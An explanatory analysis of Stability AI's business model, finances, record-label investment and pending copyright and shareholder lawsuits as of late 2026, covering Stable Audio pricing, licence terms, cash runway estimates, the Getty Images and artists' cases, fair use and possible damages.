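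Suno makes a related argument in its defence, pleading copyright misuse as well as fair use. Copyright misuse is a doctrine that can stop owners from enforcing a copyright they have used to restrain competition or to claim more than the law gives them. The majors' shares in Stability might give Suno another fact to cite, because a win in court would now weaken a competitor of a company the labels partly own. But the labels sued Suno two years before the round, so the shares cannot explain why the litigation began. Warner had also settled with Suno nine months before it.

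Independent music companies are not named among Stability's new investors, but some are working with the AI music company Suno. BMG has licensed recordings for Suno's v6 models. In April 2026, Believe, which distributes music for independent artists, blocked tracks made with Suno, but by September it was supplying Suno with music from participating artists.

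## How does Stability make money, and is $76 million enough?

Stability sells subscriptions to Stable Audio, charges developers for each use of its models, licenses the models to larger companies and does custom work for big clients. *Stability AI moves to usage-based monetization*, a note from the private-company research firm Sacra, emphasises the credit system, which brings in more revenue with every picture or track a customer makes. In a longer profile, Sacra writes that revenue comes mainly from usage fees and enterprise licences for image models. The record companies therefore bought shares in a business that seems to earn most of its money outside music.

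### Subscriptions to Stable Audio

Musicians who use the Stable Audio website buy credits by the month. Stability AI's *Stable Audio Subscription Plans and Credits* listed these prices in August 2026:

| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month | Price per credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | $12 | 660 | 1.8 cents |
| Pro | $30 | 1,800 | 1.7 cents |
| Studio | $90 | 6,000 | 1.5 cents |
| Max | $199 | 14,000 | 1.4 cents |

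How many credits a request uses depends on the number of tracks and the kind of processing. New users get 50 free credits. Monthly credits expire at the end of each billing cycle, but subscribers can buy extra ones that don't.

A subscription may not cover every professional use. In September 2025, Stable Audio's *Pricing* page listed a licence for an individual's commercial projects and music releases, but film, television, radio, games and projects with large audiences required an enterprise licence. Stability has changed its plans since then and may have changed these limits too. If they still apply, a composer with a $30 subscription would have to negotiate an enterprise licence before using the music in a film.

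If every subscriber chose the $30 plan, Stability would need about 33,000 of them to bring in $1 million a month. The company has not said how many subscribers it has.

### Payment per use

Developers can send requests from their own software to Stability's servers through an API. API credits cost one cent each and are separate from Stable Audio credits. CostBench's *Stability AI API Usage Pricing* listed Stable Image Core at 3 cents a picture and Stable Image Ultra at 8 cents in July 2026. In August, CostBench found rates as low as 0.9 cents. Stability AI's *API Price Update* lists audio generation at 20 credits, or 20 cents, though that price may predate Stable Audio 3.0.

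Stability would have to sell five million audio generations at 20 cents each, or 33 million pictures at 3 cents each, to take in $1 million. Sacra warns that computing costs put pressure on margins because every request needs substantial processing. This pressure looks weak for music. The large model makes its longest track in 1.8 seconds on an Nvidia H200, so if the chip rents for $4 an hour, computing that track costs about a fifth of a cent. This estimate leaves out idle chips and, more importantly, research and training, which Stability has to pay for however few tracks it sells.

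Customers can also use some of the models through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The large audio model is available through the AI hosting company fal.ai, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*. Resellers like these normally keep part of the price, but they already have customers Stability would otherwise have to find.

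### Enterprise licences and custom work

Organisations with more than $1 million in annual revenue need an Enterprise License to use the open models commercially, as Marshall explained in Stability's launch post for Stable Audio 3.0. Smaller ones can use the free Community License, but they must register with Stability first. Under the licence text reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, the $1 million includes affiliated companies' revenue and income unrelated to Stability's models. A game studio with $5 million in sales therefore needs the paid licence even if it only wants to generate one sound effect.

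Music Business Worldwide gives the limit as $1 million in annual recurring revenue, which usually means subscriptions and other repeat income. The licence uses annual revenue, so the limit applies to more companies.

Companies above the limit have to contact Stability for terms, and they get help adapting a model to their own recordings, according to The Decoder. The price probably varies by customer. Sacra says the enterprise package also includes dedicated support and outside audits of Stability's data security, which large buyers often require before signing a contract.

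The package also includes indemnification, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs or damages if someone sues over the product. Best AI Tools, a software directory, reports the same protection for Stable Audio 3.0. Such promises usually have a cap and exclude some cases, such as a customer deliberately imitating a famous song. They also depend on the company's ability to pay, and at the end of 2024, Stability's British company owed £41.7 million more than it owned.

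Large clients can also pay for custom work from Stability's professional services arm. Sacra cites the Electronic Arts partnership as an example of how specialised tools can earn money, but neither Stability nor EA has said what EA pays. Custom work can bring in large contracts early on, but it is harder to expand than a subscription because each new client takes more staff time.

### How free models are meant to bring in customers

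Stability gives away models that are expensive to train because it hopes some users will pay later. A developer might try the medium music model, build an app around it and pay nothing until the business passes $1 million in revenue. Others may pay sooner because they want the large model or don't want to run their own servers. People have downloaded Stable Diffusion more than 350 million times, according to TNW, so even a tiny share of users would be a lot of customers. Black Forest Labs, an image company that Robin Rombach co-founded after leaving Stability, also combines open weights with API fees and annual licences.

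But most small businesses never reach $1 million in revenue, and Stability encourages them to use the free version. Stability AI's *Stable Audio vs. competitors* advertises that businesses below that limit can run the models themselves and use the results commercially "without paying anything".

Businesses that do pass the limit may not tell Stability. A downloaded model keeps working whether or not its user has paid, and Stability can't see who is running it. Registration gives the company some idea, but users can get copies without going through its sign-up page. For example, *Stable Audio Open Small* on Hugging Face offers an identical copy of an earlier Stability model so that people can install a music program called T5ynth without a Hugging Face account. The copy comes with Stability's licence and may be legitimate, but Stability doesn't learn who downloads it.

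The free models may also be good enough to discourage customers from paying. In Stability's own listening test, the medium music model did about as well as the large one, so a small studio has little reason to pay for the large one. Stability tried to solve this problem in late 2023 by charging businesses for its most advanced models, as Nicol-Schwarz wrote in Sifted. With Stable Audio 3.0, it withheld only one of the four models.

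Customers can also switch to another company's open model. Sacra warns that if the leading models become equally good, Stability could be selling a commodity at a low margin. Stability's best defence is probably its licensed training data, which a studio's lawyers may care about more than a small difference in sound quality.

### Revenue, cash and staff

The latest detailed accounts are for 2024. They cover the British company and its subsidiaries but not the American parent, so they leave out an unknown part of the business. These are the main figures from Endole:

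| British group | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover for the year | Not given | £43.9 million |
| Cash at year end | £3.3 million | £19.1 million |
| Total assets at year end | £12.3 million | £23.5 million |
| Total liabilities at year end | £55.9 million | £65.2 million |
| Net liabilities at year end | £43.6 million | £41.7 million |
| Employees | 45 | 59 |

Endole doesn't list a profit or loss figure for Stability. The company's net liabilities fell by £1.9 million, which could have come from profit, forgiven debts or money from shareholders.

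The turnover comes to about $56 million at 2024 exchange rates. Sacra's outside estimate for the same year is $50 million, up from $8 million in 2023. But Stability reportedly took in less than $5 million in the first quarter of 2024. To reach $56 million, it would have needed to average more than $17 million in each of the other three quarters, more than three times its first-quarter revenue, just after coming close to insolvency.

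A few large contracts could explain the increase, or the American parent may have paid the British company for research or the use of its technology. The British accounts would count those payments as turnover even though they came from within the group, so customers would have paid less than £43.9 million. The total alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Staff estimates also depend on which part of the business they cover. Wikipedia, citing the Financial Times, gives 170 employees for 2024. This is almost three times the British figure and presumably includes staff worldwide.

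The British company had until 30 September 2026 to file its 2025 accounts, but no figures from them had come to light by early December. It had filed its 2024 accounts on 27 December 2025, almost 12 months after the period they covered. Stability's announcement of the August round gave no revenue, profit, cash balance or headcount. Outsiders therefore can't say with confidence whether Stability was making or losing money when the record companies invested.

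### How long would $76 million last?

The answer depends on net spending, which is the amount by which costs exceed revenue. The table below uses three rates to illustrate the range. None is a forecast, and all assume that Stability had no other cash in August 2026:

| Illustrative rate | Net spending per month | How long $76 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stability's forecast from February 2024 | $2.6 million | 29 months, to early 2029 |
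| All the money raised from June 2024 until the August 2026 round, spread evenly | $6 million | Almost 13 months, to September 2027 |
| Stability's reported loss in early 2024 | $10 million | Under 8 months, to April 2027 |

The lowest rate comes from a forecast The Decoder reported, of $5.4 million in revenue against $8 million in costs. Stability missed that forecast, taking in less than $5.4 million in the whole first quarter. The highest rate is based on its loss of more than $30 million that quarter.

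Both rates come from before the rescue. Suppliers then released Stability from large spending commitments, so its computing bill is probably much lower now. Its music models are also small by current standards.

The middle rate is the most useful because it covers the period under Akkaraju. From June 2024 to the announcement of the new round 26 months later, Stability had raised about $156 million, or $6 million a month. It started with little cash, so its net spending can't have averaged much more than that unless it borrowed heavily elsewhere. It may have averaged a lot less, because some of the money could still have been in the bank.

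By that estimate, $76 million should last about a year at the current scale, and longer if revenue has kept growing. It would not be enough to match the spending of Google or OpenAI, which also make image and video generators. Sacra points out that companies that large can sell at a loss to gain customers and bundle generation with software that businesses already buy. Stability will probably need to raise more in 2027 or 2028 unless it is already close to breaking even.

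### How does the round compare with rivals' finances?

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the song generator Suno had raised $400 million, more than five times the $76 million Stability announced a month later. Suno had already raised $250 million in 2025. It may need some of its money for the lawsuits from Universal and Sony.

Suno has two million subscribers. At an assumed price of $10 a month, they would pay it $240 million a year, more than four times the 2024 revenue of Stability's British group.

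Klay and Udio already hold licences from major labels, an advantage that their funding totals don't reflect. If Stability had to pay cash for similar licences, an advance to each of the three majors could use up much of the $76 million.

The London company Synthesia, which sells AI video software, is a good financial comparison because it also files accounts in Britain and had similar revenue in 2024. Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025* gives its results:

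| Synthesia | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $58.3 million | $113.2 million |
| Loss before tax | $59.2 million | $69.9 million |
| Net assets at year end | $197.4 million | $353.8 million |

Synthesia almost doubled its revenue but lost more money than the year before, although its loss shrank as a share of revenue. It could afford this because it had raised a lot of money from investors. At Synthesia's 2025 rate of loss, Stability's $76 million would last 13 months. Synthesia may be choosing to spend heavily on growth, so its loss isn't evidence that Stability must lose as much.

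The image generator Midjourney shows that a company in this field can make money. The Information ran the headline *Midjourney Is Profitable and Chasing Hardware Dreams. But Can It Survive Google?*, and Sacra puts the company's annual recurring revenue at about $200 million. Midjourney keeps its models on its own servers, so people can only generate images with them through its service. Stability gave up that advantage when it released Stable Diffusion.

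### Do professionals pay for such tools?

Suno's success is weak evidence of demand for Stability's products, because the two companies sell to different people. Suno makes finished songs with vocals, and its users don't have to know anything about music. Stability is mainly trying to sell to people who already make music, films or games and want a backing track, a sound effect or a replacement for eight bars of music. Stability has fewer potential customers, but a studio may pay more than a hobbyist if the tool saves a day's work and causes no legal trouble.

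Listening data is also a poor guide to this market. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning that someone faked the plays, usually to collect royalties. If the 85% rate still holds, real listening to these tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all Deezer streams.

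These figures suggest that people make far more AI songs than listeners want to hear. But Deezer counts only fully generated tracks, so its figures leave out the work of a producer who regularly uses Stable Audio to make drum loops for human singers' records. They also leave out sound effects in games and background music in advertisements, which may never reach a streaming service.

Stability publishes no direct evidence of its sales to studios, such as how many hold enterprise licences, what they pay or how many renew. Its home page displays the logos of Warner, Universal, HubSpot, Arm, Lenovo, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft Azure under a heading about innovative businesses that trust it. The two record companies are now shareholders, and Amazon and Microsoft distribute Stability's models, so the logos don't show how many companies buy the tools for their own creative work.

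Stability's researchers have also analysed 337 musical works made with AI since 2017 to find out how artists use these tools. The analysis is evidence of professional interest, but artists can use free software or a research partner's system without becoming customers. The British company's turnover is stronger evidence that someone pays Stability, and Fortune reported in December 2024 that the business was focused on its API and licensing. But it was mostly selling image generation, and the music products that the record companies might care about most are too new to appear in any published accounts.

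## Which lawsuits does Stability still face?

Most of the claims against Stability AI concern its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, a stock photography company, is suing in England and California. A group of artists is also suing in California, and a company that photographs cars brought another case in July 2026. Co-founder Cyrus Hodes is suing over the sale of his 15% of the company for $100 shortly before investors valued it at $1 billion.

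### The training images

The developers trained Stable Diffusion on pictures listed in selected parts of LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The dataset links to pictures but doesn't include them, so anyone training a model on it has to download them first. The developers trained Stable Diffusion to remove noise from pictures, and Stability later trained Stable Audio 3.0 to remove noise from recordings.

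This process can create copies at three points. The developer copies every picture it downloads. The finished model may hold some of those pictures in its weights. And a user who asks for a new picture may get one very close to a picture the model was trained on.

The training set almost certainly included Getty's photographs, because Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with distorted Getty watermarks. A watermark is a name or logo placed across a preview image to stop people from using it without paying. A model would be unlikely to put "Getty Images" across a picture of a football match unless it had been trained on many watermarked photographs.

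It is harder to determine whether the weights contain copies. The artists cite a remark by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. That 50,000-fold reduction would leave 10 bytes for a 500-kilobyte photograph, enough for about ten letters of text, so the model cannot hold a usable copy of every picture. It can still hold copies of some, because a picture that appears many times in the training data has more influence on the weights. Watermarks are an extreme case because the same few words appeared on millions of photographs.

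A stock photographer in Germany is suing the non-profit that compiled the dataset. The Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish. Stability is not a party, and a ruling about compiling the dataset would not decide whether Stability could train a model on it.

### Getty Images in England

Getty sued Stability in London in 2023, alleging among other things that training on its photographs infringed its copyright. English copyright law covers only copying in the United Kingdom. Stability was based in London but trained its models on rented computers, which can be anywhere. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It also dropped its claim about the pictures Stable Diffusion generates, along with a claim based on its database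 rights.

The English case therefore never tested whether Stability's training was lawful. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge had wording to that effect added to her order.

#### Why was the model not an "infringing copy"?

Getty's main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies, such as importing pirated DVDs, rather than making them. An importer is liable only if they know, or have reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy. An article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

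Getty used this last rule to get around its lack of evidence. It argued that Stability had brought Stable Diffusion into the UK by making it available there, and that training the model in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. Getty said this made the model an infringing copy, wherever Stability had trained it.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025 in the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). She accepted that an AI model could be an "article" even though it is not a physical object. But an infringing copy must be a copy, and she found that the weights were numbers derived from training and did not store any of Getty's pictures. Sidley's *UK First Copyright vs AI Decision* (2025) quotes her as saying that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works. Using infringing copies to make something does not make the result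 an infringing copy.

In July 2026, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about Suno's music model and ruled against the company. The evidence may partly explain the difference, because GEMA's case was about six well-known songs and Getty had no comparable finding about its photographs.

#### Trade marks

Getty won a small part of its trade mark case. The judge found infringement in some pictures with watermarks from iStock, a Getty brand, and in some pictures from version 2.1 of the model with Getty Images watermarks. The law firm CMS describes these as isolated and historic examples. Getty also claimed that Stability had damaged the reputation of its marks, but had no evidence of damage or of any change in how consumers behaved.

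Stability has more reason to worry about the judge's decision to hold it responsible, rather than the users who typed the prompts. According to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026), she did so because Stability had chosen the training data and built and operated the system. This reasoning fits a service that Stability runs itself better than a copy of the model that somebody has downloaded and altered.

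#### The appeal

In December 2025 the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* allowed Getty to appeal on secondary infringement, calling it a question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, so it would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains. Stability had won on secondary infringement and had no reason to appeal that point, although CMS writes that Stability was the party given permission.

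The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment could be found as of early December.

If Getty wins, a developer could train a model abroad and still infringe copyright by supplying it in the UK. Other AI companies would then have the same problem as Stability, since English law has no general fair use exception. If Getty loses, it has little left in England except the trade mark findings.

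### Getty Images in the United States

Getty also sued in Delaware in February 2023. The two sides argued over whether the court had personal jurisdiction, or legal power, over Stability's British company. Getty gave up the Delaware case and filed a new complaint in San Francisco on 14 August 2025. Stability had admitted that it was subject to jurisdiction in California, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2026).

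Getty may have timed its new complaint to meet the three-year limit that generally applies to American copyright claims. It filed eight days before the third anniversary of Stable Diffusion's public release.

Getty alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs. It also alleges that the watermarks confuse customers, misrepresent where the pictures came from, and weaken a famous brand. Stability asked the court to dismiss the case. In ruling on that request, a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim.

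Judge Trina Thompson let most of Getty's case continue on 23 April 2026. She found that Getty had adequately alleged confusion and that its mark had "household" status, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Getty will still need evidence for both points later, and its reputation claim in England failed for lack of evidence. LexBlog's *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI to Proceed* (2026) suggests that Getty's position could be stronger if Stability knew about the watermarks and did too little to remove them.

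The judge dismissed one claim, which Getty had brought under a law against supplying false copyright information to help or hide infringement. Getty had argued that its watermark on an AI-generated picture was such information. But Getty did not suggest in its complaint that Stability intended this, and seemed to treat the watermarks as "incidental byproducts" of memorisation during training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images mostly wins surviving motion to dismiss claims* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI lawsuits.

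Getty can amend the claim, but doing so could be awkward. It would have to argue that the watermarks were more than an accident to prove intent, while it also benefits from saying that the model memorised its photographs, because that helps show that the model contains copies of them.

On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of claims that an AI coding model had removed copyright information, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The ruling does not help Getty, but it does not settle Getty's claim either, because that claim is about adding false information, not removing it.

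The court ordered Getty Images and Stability AI to finish private mediation by 19 October 2026, and no settlement was publicly known by early December. On 13 July 2027, the judge is due to hear motions that could decide the case without a trial. A jury trial would start on 18 January 2028 and last about 14 days, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

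### Andersen v. Stability AI

Three artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, sued Stability, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in January 2023. They alleged that the companies had used billions of training images scraped from public websites, including the artists' own work. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims that October, as Managing IP's *AI platforms score early win in copyright class action* reports. The artists rewrote their complaint and added Runway, the startup that helped develop Stable Diffusion. More artists joined, and the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed by both sides in January, names eight plaintiffs.

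The artists' simplest argument is that the companies copied their pictures for training. They also make two arguments about the finished model. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, calls these the "model theory" and the "distribution theory". Under the model theory, Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy because it contains the artists' works in a transformed form. Under the distribution theory, giving someone the model amounts to giving them the works. If a court accepted the distribution theory, Stability's decision to let anyone download the weights would become a much larger problem, since people have downloaded Stable Diffusion more than 350 million times.

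On 12 August 2024 Judge Orrick found both theories plausible. Both depend on whether the model contains the artists' protected work in some form, a question he said he would return to when he had evidence. The English judge has since found that the model does not contain Getty's photographs, but her ruling doesn't bind him and concerned different pictures.

The artists also allege inducement, meaning that Stability, by releasing the model, encouraged other people to infringe. Judge Orrick let this claim proceed too. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), he said that whether the claim is one of direct infringement or inducement depends on how Stable Diffusion works and how others use it.

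Copyright claims remain against all four companies, and trademark-related claims remain only against Midjourney, as PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports. The trial was once due to begin on 8 September 2026. Instead, the judge spent that month extending the timetable, over Stability's objection:

- Each side's opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026.
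- Experts finish giving evidence before trial by 12 April 2027.
- The main motions are due on 17 June 2027, and the hearing is on 29 September 2027.

He set no trial date, but wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances."

At the September hearing, the judge will consider whether the eight artists can represent a class, a larger group of people with similar claims. The case could cover pictures by many thousands of artists if he allows this, but may cover only a modest number of pictures if he doesn't.

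In the newest suit, the car photography company Evox Productions accuses Stability, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its photographs without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

### Would fair use protect Stability?

Stability's best defence in the United States is that training is fair use. A court considering this looks at four factors:

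- what the copying was for, including whether it was "transformative", meaning that it served a new purpose
- what kind of work the defendant copied
- how much of it the defendant copied
- how the copying affects the market for the original

Photographs and illustrations are usually creative works, and Stability used whole pictures, so the second and third fair use factors help it little. The dispute is mostly about the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* says the critical question is whether the models promote new expression or substitute for the works they were trained on.

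#### What have other courts decided?

Getty's American case and the artists' case are both in the federal trial court that issued two rulings partly favourable to AI companies in June 2025. In one of them, Bartz v. Anthropic, a judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Stability copied images from the open web, which differs from both buying books and downloading them from a pirate site.

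In Kadrey v. Meta, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors' evidence was weak. He also suggested that it is hard to justify copying books to build a lucrative tool that could produce endless competing works. Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, advises plaintiffs to gather evidence of harm to their market, which Getty and the artists have had plenty of time to do.

The appeals ruling that encouraged the record labels on 29 September 2026 was the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). ROSS had trained its research tool on legal summaries from Thomson Reuters. Mills takes the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. In its own, narrower summary, the court emphasises that ROSS wanted to be "a direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose. The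 judges also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The ruling would have bound the Delaware court where Getty first sued, because Delaware is in the Third Circuit. The San Francisco court, where Getty moved its case, can consider the ruling but doesn't have to follow it. The ruling may not be final, because ROSS reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review it (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

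#### Could Stability have bought licences?

As in the Suno case, market harm can include lost licence fees. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that there are robust markets for AI training licences. It made this argument in a brief supporting authors and publishers suing OpenAI in New York.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Sag (2026) takes the other side in the same case. He argues that copyright owners have no right to control the market for a transformative use, and that a deal made to avoid a lawsuit is poor evidence of a wider market. He also thinks licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible.

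That last argument is more persuasive for the artists' pictures than for Getty's. Stability would have had to find and pay a very large number of artists, but it could have licensed Getty's 12 million photographs from one company. Getty's business is selling licences, so it can also show more easily what it lost. Getty's June 2026 deal with OpenAI adds only limited support to its case. *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes the deal as a display agreement, and permission to show pictures does not include permission to train on them.

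The artists may do better with market dilution, the argument the labels also make against Suno. Copyright does not protect an artist's style, but a judge could still count lost commissions as market harm. Sag objects that such harm is collective and speculative, while copyright protects individual works.

More guidance on fair use should arrive before the 2027 hearings. Both sides in the OpenAI case have asked the judge to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In California, the judge in music publishers' case against Anthropic called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at an October hearing, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. A ruling in either case wouldn't bind the judges in Stability's cases, but it could influence them.

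### Cyrus Hodes's 15%

Hodes says he helped start Stability and owned one million shares, or 15% of the company. Mostaque bought them all in October 2021 and May 2022 for a total of $100. In a complaint filed in July 2023, Hodes alleges that Mostaque led him to believe the company was essentially worthless while secretly turning it into a valuable image-generation business. He also alleges that Mostaque, as majority shareholder and chief executive, had a duty to tell him the truth.

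Stability called Hodes's suit "without merit", according to the Daily Journal's *Man says he cofounded Stability AI, tricked into selling out for $100* (2023), which adds that a previous similar suit had been withdrawn. In October 2023, the defence told the court that Hodes "suffers from a clear case of seller's remorse", according to Law360's *Hodes v. Mostaque et al*.

According to the Daily Journal, Hodes says Mostaque knew the $101 million investment was imminent. That part of the allegation looks weak, because Fortune reports that Coatue first emailed Mostaque in August 2022, about three months after the second sale. However, small investors valued Stability at $100 million that summer, which would have made a 15% stake worth about $15 million. If Mostaque was already talking to those investors in May, the $100 price would be hard to explain.

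The stake's value is also uncertain. *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100* (Mollman, 2023) reports the suit's figure, which fits the valuation of about $4 billion that Stability sought in 2023 but did not get. At the $1 billion valuation it did get, a 15% stake would have been worth at most $150 million, and less after new investors received their shares.

Hodes also brought the case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. He alleges fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of duty, and filed a brief on 19 April 2024, according to Lexis Legal News' *Cyrus Hodes v. Mohammad Amad Mostaque, et al*. No later ruling or settlement was known by December 2026, so the case could still be open or could have ended without public notice. Mostaque bought the shares, so he would be the obvious one to pay, but Hodes also named both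 Stability companies as defendants.

### How much could the copyright cases cost?

For registered photographs, Getty and Evox can seek the same statutory damages as the labels suing Suno, $750 to $150,000 a work, without proving a loss. Multiplying those figures by the number of photographs in each complaint gives these totals:

| | Photographs alleged | At $750 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
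| Getty Images | 12 million | $9 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Evox | 100,000 | $75 million | $15 billion |

Even the smallest total nearly equals the $76 million Stability raised in August 2026. The artists' case has no comparable figure because nobody knows how many works a class would cover.

These totals are arithmetic, not forecasts, and the real cost could be far lower. If Stability wins on fair use, it owes nothing for the training. If it loses, several rules could still shrink the bill:

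- An owner generally gets statutory damages only for works registered before the infringement began, or soon after publication. If Getty had registered 10,000 of its photographs in time, the range would be $7.5 million to $1.5 billion.
- The parts of a compilation count as one work. If Evox's 100,000 photographs belonged to 1,000 compilations, the minimum would fall from $75 million to $750,000.
- Awards above $30,000 a work require wilful infringement. Stability would argue that it honestly believed its training was fair use.

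For works that don't qualify, an owner can claim its actual losses and any profits the infringer made from the copying. A licence for one stock photograph among millions might cost very little, and Stability has never announced a profit.

The Anthropic settlement paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At that rate Stability would pay $300 million for Evox's photographs, but that is more than Evox could expect, because Anthropic was settling claims about pirated books and had far more money than Stability has. Stability's creditors wrote off more than $100 million in 2024 because they had little chance of collecting it, and Getty could face the same choice.

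### Do the licensed music models help?

The licences behind Stable Audio 3.0 cover recordings, so they give Stability no rights to pictures. Buying licences later also doesn't undo earlier copying. The company has new managers, but Stability AI Ltd. and Stability AI, Inc. are still defendants in the artists' case.

Plaintiffs could use Stability's music models against it in court. Stability trained good models with permission, which makes it harder to argue that licensing is impractical. It could answer that images are a different problem because of the scale. Its music training set has about 1.3 million recordings, while LAION-5B lists more than 4,500 times as many images.

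### What do investors risk?

The record companies and Electronic Arts can't lose more on their shares than they paid for them. But a company must pay its creditors before its shareholders, and Getty would become a creditor if it won damages. Preferred shares would not put the investors ahead of Getty, because such shares give priority only over other shareholders.

A court order to stop supplying Stable Diffusion could hurt Stability more than paying damages. The company seems to earn most of its money from image models, and training a replacement on licensed pictures would take time and money. The order would do little about the copies people have already downloaded. A settlement would be less drastic, but if Stability paid part of it in shares, the existing investors would own less of the company.

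The record companies also have conflicting interests in the outcome. A fair use victory for Stability would protect their shares, but it would give Suno a useful precedent against Universal and Sony. If each label paid close to the $6.9 million average for the August round, it would probably gain more from a ruling that training requires a licence, even if that ruling made its Stability shares worthless.
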